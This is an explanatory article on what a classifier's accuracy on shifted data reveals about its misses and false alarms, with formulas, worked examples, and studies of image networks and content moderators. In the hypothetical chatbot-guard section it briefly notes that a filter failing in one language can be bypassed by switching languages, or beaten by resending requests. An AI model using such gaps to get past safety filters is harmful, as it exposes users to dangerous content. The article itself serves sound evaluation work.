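# Inferring the kinds of errors a classifier makes from its accuracy on shifted data

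## What accuracy on shifted data measures and what it leaves out

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Email providers use classifiers to separate spam from ordinary mail, hospitals use them to pick out scans that may show a tumour, and AI companies use them to catch dangerous requests before a chatbot answers. Developers build a classifier from training data, which are examples with known classes, and then test it on other examples. They usually report its accuracy, which is the number of correct predictions divided by the total number of predictions. A classifier that gets 930 of 1,000 test cases right has an accuracy of 93%.

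That 93% holds for data that resemble the training data. In use, a classifier often meets inputs from a different distribution, which researchers call shifted or out-of-distribution data, and its accuracy on them can be much lower. Someone who learns that a classifier scores 50% on shifted data knows that half of its predictions were wrong, but not which ones. The errors may all be dangerous cases it let through, all harmless cases it blocked, or a mixture, and the remedies differ. How much anyone can infer about the errors from the accuracy depends on what else they know.

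### Scores, thresholds and the four outcomes

Most classifiers compute a score before they assign a label. As Detavernier and De Bock (2025) describe in *Robustness quantification*, a probabilistic classifier usually estimates the probability of each possible class from the input's features, then picks the most probable class. With two classes, one probability is enough because the two add up to 1. The score is the estimated probability that a case is positive, meaning that it belongs to the class someone wants to flag, such as spam, tumours or dangerous requests. The classifier labels a case positive if its score is above a chosen threshold.

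Google's teaching page *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* describes a spam filter that scores one email 0.99 and another 0.51. With the threshold at 0.5, both emails go to the spam folder. With the threshold at 0.95, the same model sends only the first there. Raising the threshold generally means that fewer legitimate emails land in the spam folder and more spam reaches the inbox. A threshold of 0.5 has no special status, and Google advises against it when one kind of error is worse than the other or when one class is much rarer.

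Each case is either positive or negative, and the classifier labels it as one or the other, so there are four possible outcomes. The confusion matrix is a table showing the number of cases with each outcome.

| | Labelled positive | Labelled negative |
|---|---|---|
| **Truly positive** | Correct flag (true positive) | Miss (false negative) |
| **Truly negative** | False alarm (false positive) | Correct pass (true negative) |

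Some publications put the true classes in the rows, as here, and others put them in the columns. Two rates can be calculated from the table. Recall is the share of truly positive cases that the classifier flags, calculated as correct flags divided by the sum of correct flags and misses. The false alarm rate is the share of truly negative cases that it flags, calculated as false alarms divided by the sum of false alarms and correct passes.

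Each of those rates concerns one class only, whereas accuracy pools the two. *Producing Plankton Classifiers that are Robust to Dataset Shift* (2024) writes accuracy as a weighted sum, in which each class contributes its own recall multiplied by its share of the cases. For two classes, with the base rate as the true share of positive cases, this becomes:

accuracy = base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × (1 − false alarm rate)

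Very different pairs of recall and false alarm rate can give the same accuracy. Accuracy can also be high for a classifier that gives every case the same label, if most cases belong to that class. Google notes that where only 1% of cases are positive, a model that labels everything negative scores 99%. The ICO's *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023), guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, gives the example of an inbox where 90% of the mail is spam. A filter that labels everything spam is 90% accurate, but no genuine email arrives. If the class proportions were reversed, these two classifiers would score 1% and 10%, even though they would still label every case as before.

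### How the data can shift

*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines a distribution shift as any difference between the joint distribution of inputs and labels in training and in testing. The joint distribution, p(x, y), is how often each input x occurs together with each label y. It factors as either p(x) × p(y | x) or p(y) × p(x | y). In the standard kinds of shift, one factor changes while the other stays fixed (*Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs*, 2025).

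In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while the relation between input and label, p(y | x), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The correct label for a pedestrian is the same at night, but the contrast and brightness are unlike anything in the training set, so good results on daytime images don't establish what the model will predict on nighttime ones.

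Label shift, also known as prior probability shift, changes how common each label is, p(y), but not what cases of each class look like, p(x | y). *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, illustrates it with diagnosis from symptoms while the prevalence of diseases changes. For example, flu patients have the same symptoms in January as in July, but there are more of them in January. Under pure label shift, recall and the false alarm rate stay the same, but accuracy can change. Suppose a test has a recall of 90% and a false alarm rate of 40%. Its accuracy is 75% if half the patients are ill, 63% if a tenth are ill, and 87% if nine tenths are ill. Somebody who saw only the drop from 75% to 63% might wrongly conclude that the test had got worse at recognising the disease.

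In concept shift, the inputs stay the same but the relation between input and label, p(y | x), changes. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of soft drink names, which vary across the United States, so a translation system that follows one region's usage produces the wrong word in another. The criteria for diagnosing mental illness also change over time, so the correct label for the same patient can change.

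In the textbook's extreme example of concept shift, the pictures stay the same but every "cat" label becomes "dog" and vice versa. A classifier that was 95% accurate is now 5% accurate, although its outputs have not changed. Nobody could detect the shift from the pictures or the predictions. The textbook concludes that learning a robust classifier is impossible without some assumption about how the old and new distributions relate. Diagnosing errors without true labels has the same limit, because every such diagnosis rests on an assumption about the kind of shift.

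How a shift arose can be a strong hint about the errors a classifier makes. The textbook describes a startup that wanted a blood test for a disease found mostly in older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so the company took its healthy samples from university students. The two groups also differed in age, hormone levels, diet and much else, and a classifier could separate them almost perfectly. In a clinic, though, nearly everyone who came for the test would be an older man. A classifier that had in effect learned to distinguish older people's blood from younger people's would flag almost all of them, ill or not.

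Real shifts often combine several kinds of shift, and the terms for them are used loosely. Hodge and colleagues deliberately use "out-of-distribution" broadly, to include novelties, outliers and anomalies, and they illustrate label shift with a class that did not exist in training. A classifier cannot be right about examples from a new class, because that class is not among its options. A reported "out-of-distribution accuracy" could refer to any of these situations.

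### Four classifiers that all score 50%

In a hypothetical test, four classifiers screen 1,000 chatbot requests, all unlike the training data. Half the requests are in English and half in another language, with 250 dangerous and 250 safe requests in each. The first classifier labels every request safe, and the second labels every request dangerous. The third labels each request by a coin flip. The fourth is right about every English request and wrong about all the rest. Each row below is one classifier's confusion matrix.

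| Classifier | Dangerous, flagged | Dangerous, missed | Safe, flagged | Safe, passed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything "safe" | 0 | 500 | 0 | 500 | 50% |
| Everything "dangerous" | 500 | 0 | 500 | 0 | 50% |
| Coin flip | about 250 | about 250 | about 250 | about 250 | about 50% |
| Right in English only | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 50% |

With the first classifier, every dangerous request reaches the chatbot. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for the guard models that screen AI systems, describes the harm of a high miss rate as exposing users to unsafe content. This failure is also hard to notice, because legitimate users have nothing to complain about and a log with no flags looks the same as one from a day with no dangerous requests.

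The second classifier has a recall of 100% but is useless in the opposite way, because it blocks all 500 safe requests. *TRACE* associates this loss of usability with a high false alarm rate. Operators would hear about the problem within hours and probably switch the classifier off. Which failure is worse depends on the task. In the ICO's example of a filter for job applications, where "positive" means qualified, a false alarm wastes an interview, while a miss means a good candidate loses the chance of a job.

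On average, the coin flip lets through half the dangerous requests and blocks half the safe ones, though the count in each cell would typically vary by about eleven. If the coin is flipped again for each attempt, a user can resend a refused request until it gets through, which takes two attempts on average, counting the first.

The fourth classifier has the same confusion matrix as the coin flip, apart from chance variation, but it classifies every English request correctly. In the other language, it blocks every harmless request and allows every dangerous one, so anyone who notices this can get past the filter by switching languages. An engineer who noticed it could raise the classifier's accuracy to 100% without retraining by reversing its labels on non-English requests. The confusion matrix matches the coin flip's only because the dangerous and safe requests are each split evenly between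 the languages. If the English half had held 400 dangerous requests and 100 safe ones, and the other half the reverse, the row would read 400, 100, 400, 100, and the classifier would look like one that flags too readily. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that pooling dissimilar shifted examples into one score can hide failures of this sort.

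Researchers who compare machine vision with human vision ran into the same problem. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, observe that accuracy on distorted images gives the degree of failure but not its manner. An earlier paper by Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, supplies a measure for the difference, which they call error consistency. It starts from the share of cases on which two classifiers are both right or both wrong, and corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

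κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two independent classifiers with 50% accuracy would both be right on a quarter of the cases and both be wrong on another quarter, so they would agree in this sense on half the cases. The "safe" and "dangerous" classifiers above never agree, because each is right exactly where the other is wrong. Their κ is therefore (0 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = −1, the lowest value possible for two classifiers with equal accuracy.

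### What each kind of information allows

Yu and colleagues sort the methods for evaluating models on shifted data by what data the evaluator has. An evaluator with labelled test data can test the model directly. One with unlabelled test data can only predict its performance, and one with no test data has only the properties of the model and its training set to work from. The reader of a published accuracy figure doesn't fit neatly into this scheme, because the evaluator had labels but published only one number computed from them.

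Accuracy alone gives the total of misses and false alarms, here 500, which is the same for all four classifiers. It also doesn't show which predictions are errors. Detavernier and De Bock point out that even at 99% accuracy, a user still wants to know whether a particular prediction is among the 1% that are wrong.

Counting the predicted labels adds a good deal of information and requires no true labels. The four classifiers flag 0, 1,000, about 500 and 500 requests, so the counts identify the first two but don't distinguish the last two from each other.

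A classifier's scores contain information that its labels leave out. A classifier that labels every request safe may give them all a score of 0.02, so no threshold can separate the dangerous requests from the safe ones. Or its scores may range from 0.1 to 0.45, with the dangerous requests at the top, so a lower threshold would separate them. Checking whether the dangerous requests score higher requires some true labels, and the usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. Calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, also takes true labels to check.

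With a random labelled sample, one can estimate the whole confusion matrix, including recall. Even a small sample can distinguish the coin flip from the fourth classifier, which works only in English, but only if someone thinks to split the results by language. With ten requests in each language, the fourth classifier gets all ten right in English and none right in the other language, a result that a coin would produce about once in a million tries. Without the split, the same results show only that ten of the twenty answers were right.

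## Working out what the accuracy figure alone fixes

A classifier with 88% accuracy gets 12% of cases wrong. To split that 12% into misses and false alarms, a reader needs other numbers. The base rate (the share of cases that are positive) is often the easiest to find, because a description of the test set may include it. Below, a is the accuracy and b is the base rate. Misses and false alarms are shares of all cases, not of one class, so if positives make up 10% of the data and the classifier misses 60% of them, misses are 6%.

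### Limits from the accuracy and the base rate

Every error is either a miss or a false alarm, so the two add up to 1 − a. Misses therefore can't exceed 1 − a. They can't exceed b either, because a classifier cannot miss more positives than there are. The lower limit comes from the negatives. False alarms can't exceed 1 − b, so if there are more errors than negatives, the surplus must be misses, and the surplus is (1 − a) − (1 − b), or b − a. Together:

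max(0, b − a) ≤ misses ≤ min(b, 1 − a)

Swapping the classes gives the limits for false alarms:

max(0, 1 − a − b) ≤ false alarms ≤ min(1 − b, 1 − a)

If we know what share of cases are positive, accuracy alone can sometimes usefully limit how many positives the classifier misses. If 10% of cases are positive and accuracy is 95%, misses make up at most 5% of all cases, so the classifier catches at least half the positives. If half the cases are positive and accuracy is 30%, the classifier gets 70% of cases wrong. At most 50% can be false alarms, so at least 20% are misses, which is two in five positives.

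With b = 10% and a = 88%, though, there are more errors than positives, and the classifier may miss all the positives or none. The same is true of any base rate smaller than both the accuracy and the error rate. If 1% of requests to a chatbot are dangerous, a classifier with any accuracy from 1% to 99% could catch all of them or none.

False alarms are much easier to estimate when positives are rare. If 1% of requests are dangerous, as before, and accuracy is 60%, misses can account for at most 1 of the 40 percentage points of error, so false alarms make up between 39% and 40% of all requests. The operator then knows that the filter wrongly blocks about two in five requests, but not whether it stops the dangerous ones.

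*Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (2022) treats the problem geometrically. On a plot of recall against the false alarm rate, all classifiers with the same accuracy lie on one straight line, whose slope is the number of negatives divided by the number of positives. At a base rate of 10%, the slope is 9, and the line for 88% accuracy runs from a recall of zero with a false alarm rate of 2.2% to a recall of 100% with a false alarm rate of 13.3%. Locating the classifier on this line requires one more number.

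### Adding the predicted positive rate

That number can be the predicted positive rate, q, which anyone with the classifier's outputs can count. Call the true positives t. The classifier flags q of all cases, so false alarms are q − t. Positives make up b of all cases, so misses are b − t. What remains is the correct passes, 1 − b − q + t. Accuracy is the true positives plus the correct passes:

a = 2t + 1 − b − q

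Solving for t and substituting it into the other two expressions gives:

true positives = (a + b + q − 1) / 2

misses = (1 + b − a − q) / 2

false alarms = (1 + q − a − b) / 2

Powers (2020), in *Evaluation*, states the same identity in terms of recall and adds that any three non-redundant ratios determine all the others. Precision, the share of flagged cases that are truly positive, can therefore often replace q.

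Here is the earlier example again, with a base rate of 10%, an accuracy of 88% and three different values of q.

| Predicted positive rate | True positives | Misses | False alarms | Share of positives missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 10% | 2% | 100% |
| 10% | 4% | 6% | 6% | 60% |
| 22% | 10% | 0% | 12% | 0% |

Here q must lie between 2% and 22%. Within that range, recall rises by five percentage points for every one-point increase in q. With accuracy fixed, each additional positive the classifier catches comes with one additional false alarm, so it flags two more cases. In the middle row, the classifier flags exactly as many cases as there are positives but misses most of those positives, so matching the number of positives does not guarantee good recall.

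Real classifiers differ in this way. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested language models as content moderators on seven sets of examples, with about half the examples harmful. Gemma-2-9B and gpt-4.1-mini had similar accuracies, 82.7% and 84.7%, but Gemma missed 7.5% of the harmful items and flagged 27.2% of the harmless ones, whereas gpt-4.1-mini missed 24.9% and flagged 5.7%. Those rates imply that Gemma flagged about 60% of all items and gpt-4.1-mini about 40%. Someone who had only the two accuracies and those two shares could have recovered the miss rates with the formula above.

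The formula is sensitive to rounding, especially when positives are rare. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two automated judges that look for policy violations in 1,000 chatbot responses, 83 of which are violations. One judge has 85% accuracy and 76% recall. The other has 90% accuracy but only 57% recall, so choosing by accuracy would select the judge that misses more violations. The second judge flags 116 responses, and its exact accuracy is 89.5%. A reader who sees this rounded to 90% has to allow for anything from 89.5% to 90.5%, which the formula converts to a recall between 57% and 63%. If only 1% of responses were violations, a half-point change in accuracy would change the recall by 25 points.

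The three numbers must also come from the same test at the same threshold. With an 88% accuracy, a 10% base rate and a predicted positive rate of 30%, the formula gives −4% for misses, so at least one of the figures must come from another test. Fazekas and Kovács (2023), in *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*, automate this kind of check in software. In its simplest form, the method checks whether any possible pair of true positive and true negative counts reproduces all the published scores, allowing for rounding. If none does, either the scores or the description of the test must be wrong.

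A discrepancy can be too small to notice by eye. In *Performance metrics in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) construct a test with 50 positives and 150 negatives in which the classifier gets 84% of the positives and 94% of the negatives right. Its accuracy must be 91.5%, but a reported figure of 91.33% would look plausible. They also show that a sound result can fail such a check when researchers split their data into several parts, test on each in turn and average the scores, as they often do. In one constructed example, the averaged scores implied a base rate of 21.3% when the true one was 20%, because the identity holds for a single pooled table and not for averages over several.

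### Why the method fails with many classes

With two classes, the confusion matrix has four cells. As shares they add up to 1, which leaves three unknowns, and a, b and q give three equations. With ten classes, there are 100 cells and 99 unknowns. The true shares of the classes give nine independent constraints (the tenth share follows from the rest), the shares of the predicted labels give nine more, and the accuracy gives one. These 19 constraints leave 80 unknowns.

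Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, counts the possible results of small tests. When a classifier sorts ten items into two classes, there are 286 possible results across all true class mixes. If it gave one label four times and the other six times, 35 of them remain. If the true split is also known to be five and five, only five remain, with accuracies of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, so the accuracy identifies the result.

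With three classes, the accuracy and the totals for each class and label are not enough to determine which errors a classifier makes. For example, a classifier tested on 100 cats, 100 dogs and 100 foxes could use each label 100 times and have zero accuracy. It could do this by calling every cat a dog, every dog a fox and every fox a cat, or by calling every cat a fox, every fox a dog and every dog a cat.

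Some limits on the errors for a single class still hold. If a class makes up 10% of the cases and the classifier uses its label for only 3%, then at least 7% of all cases, or 70% of the class, are misses for that class. The class's misses also can't exceed the total error. If the classifier gives every case the same label, each case's true class determines its place in the table, so the whole table is fixed however many classes there are.

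### When accuracy is below 50%

People often read a two-class accuracy below 50% as "worse than guessing", and some go on to conclude that the classifier has its labels backwards. Whether that is right depends on what guessing would have scored. Suppose the classifier flags q of all cases without regard to whether they are positive. It would then be right about positives in b × q of all cases and about negatives in (1 − b) × (1 − q), so:

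expected accuracy = bq + (1 − b)(1 − q)

*The Problem with Kappa* (Powers, 2012) traces this estimate to a 1960 paper by Cohen. Cohen's kappa corrects the accuracy for it, using the same formula that Geirhos and colleagues use for the agreement between two classifiers. The effect of the correction depends on the class mix and the label counts. Baygin and colleagues give two tables with 85% agreement. Kappa is 0.70 in the table where the expected agreement is 50%, but only 0.32 in the other, where both sets of labels are lopsided and the expected agreement is 78%.

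Some algebra shows what it means to fall short of the expected accuracy:

a − expected accuracy = 2b(1 − b) × (recall − false alarm rate)

The left side is negative exactly when the classifier flags a smaller share of the positives than of the negatives. Its predictions are then negatively correlated with the true labels. Collot and colleagues use the standard name Youden's J for the difference between recall and the false alarm rate, and describe a negative value as systematic misclassification, which flipping the output could correct.

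The three classifiers below all have an accuracy of 10%.

| Base rate | Predicted positive rate | Recall | False alarm rate | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| 10% | 80% | 0% | 89% | 26% |
| 50% | 50% | 10% | 90% | 50% |

The first classifier answers "positive" every time. Its accuracy is exactly what one would expect from its label counts, so nothing is reversed. The other two do tend to give the opposite of the true label. Flipping the predicted labels would raise all three to 90% accuracy, so flipping is a poor test of whether a classifier was backwards. After the flip, the first answers "negative" every time and catches no positives, while the second and third catch 100% and 90% of them, with false alarm rates of about 10%.

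*Data Curation Matters* (Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues, 2025) reports such single-label classifiers in practice. But an accuracy equal to one class's share of the data doesn't prove that a classifier gives every case the same label. At a 10% base rate, a classifier that flags nothing is 90% accurate, and so is one that flags 10% of cases and catches half the positives.

Even without q, the accuracy and base rate are sometimes enough to tell whether a classifier did better or worse than chance. The accuracy expected by chance is a weighted average of b and 1 − b, so it lies between the shares of the two classes. An accuracy below the smaller share is therefore below chance, and one above the larger share is above chance, however many of each label the classifier assigns. When the classes are equal, both shares are 50%, which is why the familiar comparison with 50% works on such tests.

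For accuracies in between, whether the classifier beats chance depends on q, the share of cases it flags as positive. Suppose 10% of cases are positive and accuracy is 40%. If the classifier flags half of all cases, it has missed every positive, which is worse than chance. If it flags 70%, it has caught every positive and correctly left a third of the negatives unflagged, which is better than chance despite the low accuracy. At q = 62.5%, it only matches chance, because flagging cases at random at that rate also gives an expected accuracy of 40%.

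"Chance" has a second meaning in the literature. *Thought-based interaction*, an article on classifying brain signals, takes a test with 20 cases of one pattern and 60 of the other and puts the chance level at 75%, the score for always giving the more common answer. A classifier that gave that answer at random three times in four would have an expected accuracy of only 62.5%. The 75% figure is the right baseline for deciding whether a classifier beats a constant answer. To decide whether its predictions are negatively correlated with the true labels, its accuracy has to be compared with that expected from random answers in the same proportions as its own.

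On a small test, a classifier can score below chance by luck. If the test has two equal classes, guessing has an expected accuracy of 50%. For a classifier that gets 16 of 40 cases right, the 95% interval around its 40% score runs from 26% to 55%, by the Wilson formula that Baygin and colleagues use, so guessing could easily explain the score. With 160 of 400 right, the interval is 35% to 45%, and guessing is no longer a plausible explanation.

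These intervals assume that cases are independent, which may not be true of a shifted test set if many of its examples come from a few sources. In one of Baygin and colleagues' constructed examples, ten people supply 700 recordings and the classifier gets 85.7% of them right. Treating the recordings as independent gives an interval of 83% to 88%, while resampling by person gives 68% to 92%.

Classifiers do sometimes score reliably below chance. *Teaching Key Machine Learning Principles Using Anti-learning Datasets* (2020) presents three constructed datasets on which naive Bayes, a standard method, got every held-out case wrong when the researchers held out one case at a time and trained on the rest. One of the datasets has 256 cases, split evenly between true and false. With an even split, this test procedure alone can produce a score of zero. Removing a "true" case leaves "false" in the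 majority, and vice versa, so a rule that always predicts the more common training label gets the removed case wrong. Each round trains a new classifier, so a score of zero doesn't mean that any one of them reverses the labels in general.

A score equal to the expected accuracy doesn't prove that the predictions are uninformative, either. The filter that was right about every English request and wrong about every non-English one scored 50%, which is the accuracy expected from its label counts.

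### What to ask for

The most useful thing to request is the confusion matrix, in counts. Fazekas and Kovács observe that publications rarely print it. *The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments* (2019) describes an attempt to rebuild the matrix from other published scores for 2,456 results. About a third of them, 823, had too little information to do this.

If the developer won't share the matrix, a two-class matrix can be reconstructed from the number of cases in each class, the number the classifier labelled positive, and the number it got right. These should all come from the same test set at the same threshold, and they should be counts, which avoid the rounding problem. It also helps to confirm which class the developer calls positive, because confusing the two makes misses look like false alarms. With more than two classes, a reader interested in one class needs at least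 its row of the matrix, which shows the labels its members received.

Medical researchers have written such requests into their reporting rules. The items to report under the EQUATOR Network's *The STARD reporting guideline for writing diagnostic accuracy study articles* include a table of test results against the true condition, and accuracy estimates with their precision, such as 95% intervals. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) sets minimum reporting criteria for studies of AI tests. Its checklist also covers the reason for the chosen threshold, how an external test set differs from the training data, and whether the condition is as common in the data as among the intended users.

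The mix of classes in the data can change which classifier looks better. Hu's two moderators were two points apart in accuracy on data that were half harmful. If only 1% of the content were harmful and each model kept its miss and false alarm rates, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy would fall to 73% and gpt-4.1-mini's would rise to 94%. gpt-4.1-mini would still miss about a quarter of the harmful items.

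## Counting the predicted labels to detect single-label collapse

Single-label collapse means that a classifier gives all or nearly all inputs the same label. It is the easiest failure to detect, because counting the predicted labels reveals it. A count can also reveal prediction skew, a milder gap between the shares of predicted labels and the shares of true labels, but only if the true shares are roughly known.

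### The count and its entropy

The procedure starts with a tally. Run the classifier on the shifted data, count how often it uses each label, and divide by the number of inputs. With two labels, this gives the predicted positive rate. With 16 or 1,000 labels a summary helps, and the usual one is Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ qₖ log₂ qₖ

Here qₖ is the share of inputs that receive label k, and labels that the classifier never uses contribute zero. The result, in bits, is zero when every input gets the same label and highest when the classifier uses all labels equally often. The maximum is 1 bit for two labels, 4 bits for 16, and about 10 bits for 1,000.

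Suppose a classifier with 16 labels gives one of them to 92.32% of its inputs and spreads the rest evenly, so that each of the other 15 gets 0.512%. The common label contributes 0.9232 × log₂(1/0.9232), or 0.11 bits, to the entropy. Each of the others contributes 0.00512 × log₂(1/0.00512), or 0.039 bits, for a combined 0.58. The total is about 0.7 bits out of a possible 4. Raising 2 to that power gives 1.6, so the classifier's output is less varied than if it used just two labels equally often.

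The entropy of the predicted-label counts is different from the entropy of a single prediction, which is computed from the probabilities that a classifier gives to all the labels for one input and measures how unsure it is about that input. A classifier can be unsure about every input and still always choose the same label, in which case the entropy of the counts is zero.

Entropy is only a rough guide. It doesn't identify the common label, so a classifier that flags 15% of cases and one that flags 85% both have an entropy of 0.61 bits. A low value may also be correct: if there are two classes and 90% of inputs belong to one, a perfect classifier has an entropy of 0.47 bits. With many labels, even a large skew lowers entropy only modestly. A classifier that gives one of 1,000 labels to a quarter of its inputs and spreads the rest evenly still has about 8.3 bits, out of a maximum of about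 10. Small samples lower entropy artificially, since 64 inputs can't produce more than 6 bits even if each gets a different label.

So the count needs a second comparison, label by label, with the expected true shares. A label can't be right more often than its class occurs. If a classifier uses a label for 30% of inputs and only 20% belong to that class, at least 10% of all inputs are errors. Adding up these excesses gives the lowest error rate that the count allows, with bₖ as the true share of class k:

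error rate ≥ Σ max(0, qₖ − bₖ)

### Image classifiers under noise

In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017) used the entropy of the count, which they call response distribution entropy, to compare people with three neural networks. Their photographs came from 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and bottle, with equally many from each. A perfect observer would use every label equally often, giving an entropy of 4 bits. People saw each photograph for a fifth of a second, followed by a masking pattern, and then had a second and a half to click on a category. The networks had been trained on 1,000 finer categories, which the researchers mapped onto the 16.

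In one experiment, the researchers lowered the contrast of the photographs and added random noise to every pixel. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, noise of up to 0.1 in either direction cut VGG-16's accuracy from 90% to 44%, GoogLeNet's from 82% to 34% and AlexNet's from 70% to 19%. The five human participants' accuracy fell only from about 81% to 75%. With noise of up to 0.35, the networks did no better than chance (about 6% with 16 categories), and most of their answers were the same category.

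| Network | Most common label | Share of images | Highest possible entropy | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | bottle | 92.32% | 0.7 bits | 14% |
| GoogLeNet | bottle | 85.71% | 1.2 bits | 21% |
| VGG-16 | dog | 62.50% | 2.4 bits | 44% |

The last two columns are upper limits, calculated with the formulas above from the share of the most common label and the equal class sizes. The networks' actual accuracy was far below VGG-16's limit of 44%.

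People still got nearly half the photographs right at that noise level, so their answers might have been more even only because they could see more. Geirhos and colleagues therefore also compared people and networks at noise levels that gave them similar accuracy. People's accuracy fell to about 17% with noise of up to 0.60, and the networks reached the same accuracy with noise between 0.10 and 0.19. People still spread their answers fairly evenly over the 16 categories, while the networks increasingly favoured a few.

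The follow-up paper *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) extended the comparison to twelve kinds of distortion and found that the favoured label changed with the distortion. ResNet-152 labelled almost everything "bottle" under strong pixel noise, but favoured "dog" or "bird" when the phases of the image's spatial frequencies were scrambled. It is therefore best to count the labels separately for each kind of shifted data. If half of a test set collapses to "bottle" and the other half to "dog", the pooled count shows two popular labels but does not reveal that each half collapsed to a single label. The researchers took the same precaution with people, computing the entropy for each participant before averaging, because one person's favourite category can offset another's.

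They also trained new networks from scratch on distorted images. When tested on the kinds of distortion they were trained on, these networks used the 16 labels almost equally often, with entropy close to 4 bits, even at the hardest noise levels, where their accuracy was low. Low accuracy on degraded images therefore doesn't imply that a classifier has collapsed to a single label.

Higher entropy is also not always an improvement. The researchers tried choosing labels at random in proportion to a network's probabilities, instead of always taking the most probable label. This made the label counts more even, but at a noise level where people scored 75%, matching people's entropy reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy to below 10%.

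The accuracy gap in these experiments has since closed. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of distorted images, found that the best vision models match or beat people even on distortions the models have probably never seen. The difference in error patterns has lasted longer. Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, reanalyzed the 2018 data for one-way confusions, such as labeling cats as dogs more often than dogs as cats. People had some imbalance in 71% of category pairs, but it averaged only 4 percentage points. The networks had it in 54% of pairs, with an average of 14 points, because they mislabeled images from many categories with the same few labels. The original three networks did not differ significantly from people in accuracy in this analysis. Fifteen newer models, including vision transformers, also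 had more one-way confusion than people. Measuring this confusion requires true labels, so counting the predicted labels alone would not reveal it.

### Reading a skew when the true shares are known

Collapse is obvious from the count alone, but judging a partial skew requires comparing the predicted shares with the true ones. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues, 2026) reports the true shares for four shifts. Two involve photographs from 1,000 categories with added noise or fog. The other two involve microscope images of lymph node tissue. A network learned to find breast cancer that had spread, using images from one hospital, and then received images from another hospital with different stains and scanners. The last column shows the predictions after the network had adjusted itself to the new data by entropy minimisation.

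| Shift | Label | True share | Predicted share | Predicted share after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate noise | Christmas stocking | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Heavy fog | Geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |
| Hospital 2 to hospital 4 | Tumour | 50.2% | 37.2% | 47.6% |
| Hospital 2 to hospital 5 | Tumour | 50.4% | 15.0% | 0.0% |

Before any adaptation, the network labelled a quarter of the foggy images "geyser". Even if it found every real geyser, about 99% of those labels were wrong, and these mistakes alone make the error rate at least 25%.

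The count from hospital 5 is more serious because it limits how many tumour patches the network can have found. The network labelled 15.0% of the image patches as tumour, but 50.4% were tumour. If every one of those labels was right, the network's recall was about 30%, and any false alarm would make it lower. So the network missed at least 70% of the tumour patches. This calculation requires only the overall share of tumour patches, not the true label of any individual patch.

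The same two numbers also limit how reliable a "normal" label can be. The network labelled 85.0% of patches normal, but only 49.6% were, so at least 35.4% of all patches were tumours labelled normal. A "normal" label was therefore wrong at least 42% of the time. At hospital 4, the limit on recall is much looser, at 74%.

The count does not set a lower limit on recall. The count from hospital 5 would be the same if all the flagged patches were healthy, in which case recall would be 0%. Finding where recall lies between 0% and 30% requires the accuracy or some labelled cases.

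With many classes, labels that the classifier rarely or never predicts matter as much as those it predicts too often. In another of Nielen and colleagues' tests, African elephants made up 0.09% of the images, but the network labeled only 0.00% of the images "African elephant", after rounding. The network had almost lost the ability to identify elephants, yet the change was too small to noticeably affect accuracy or entropy.

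### How adaptation turns a skew into a collapse

In the last column of the table, two skews grow into near-total collapse. The cause is test-time adaptation, in which a deployed model keeps adjusting its parameters to the unlabelled data it receives, in order to recover accuracy after a shift. The most common form, entropy minimisation, changes the model slightly to lower the average entropy of its predictions, which makes them more confident. The method relies on confident predictions being right more often.

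Making each prediction more confident would not by itself change any labels. A patch with a 73% probability of being normal would move towards 100% normal, and likewise for tumour. But the patches share the model's parameters, so a change that makes predictions for the majority more confident also moves predictions for the minority in the same direction.

In a simplified case, the model gives 85 patches a 73% probability of being normal and 15 a 73% probability of being tumours, and adaptation can only shift all the scores by the same amount. At first, each patch pulls the scores equally hard towards its own label, so the 85 outweigh the 15 and all the scores move towards normal. As the scores move, the 15 become less certain and pull more weakly. They soon cross the threshold and begin to pull towards normal as well, so every patch ends up labelled normal.

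If the initial probabilities were 98% instead of 73%, the process would stop early, with all 15 tumour labels intact. Making the majority more confident would bring little further gain, while the minority's opposing pull would strengthen as its confidence fell. In this simplified case, a skewed count leads to collapse only if the model also separates the groups poorly.

Nielen and colleagues describe a similar process in real networks. A network turns each image into a list of numbers, its features, and during training the features of each class form a cluster on one side of a decision boundary. A shift can move part of one cluster across the boundary and into another. In their hospital example, more than half of the tumour patches had crossed to the normal side before adaptation began. Adaptation usually moves the features and leaves the boundary in place, so it treats the merged patches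 as one group and pulls them closer together. More patches then cross over, and each update starts from a more skewed count of predicted labels than the last.

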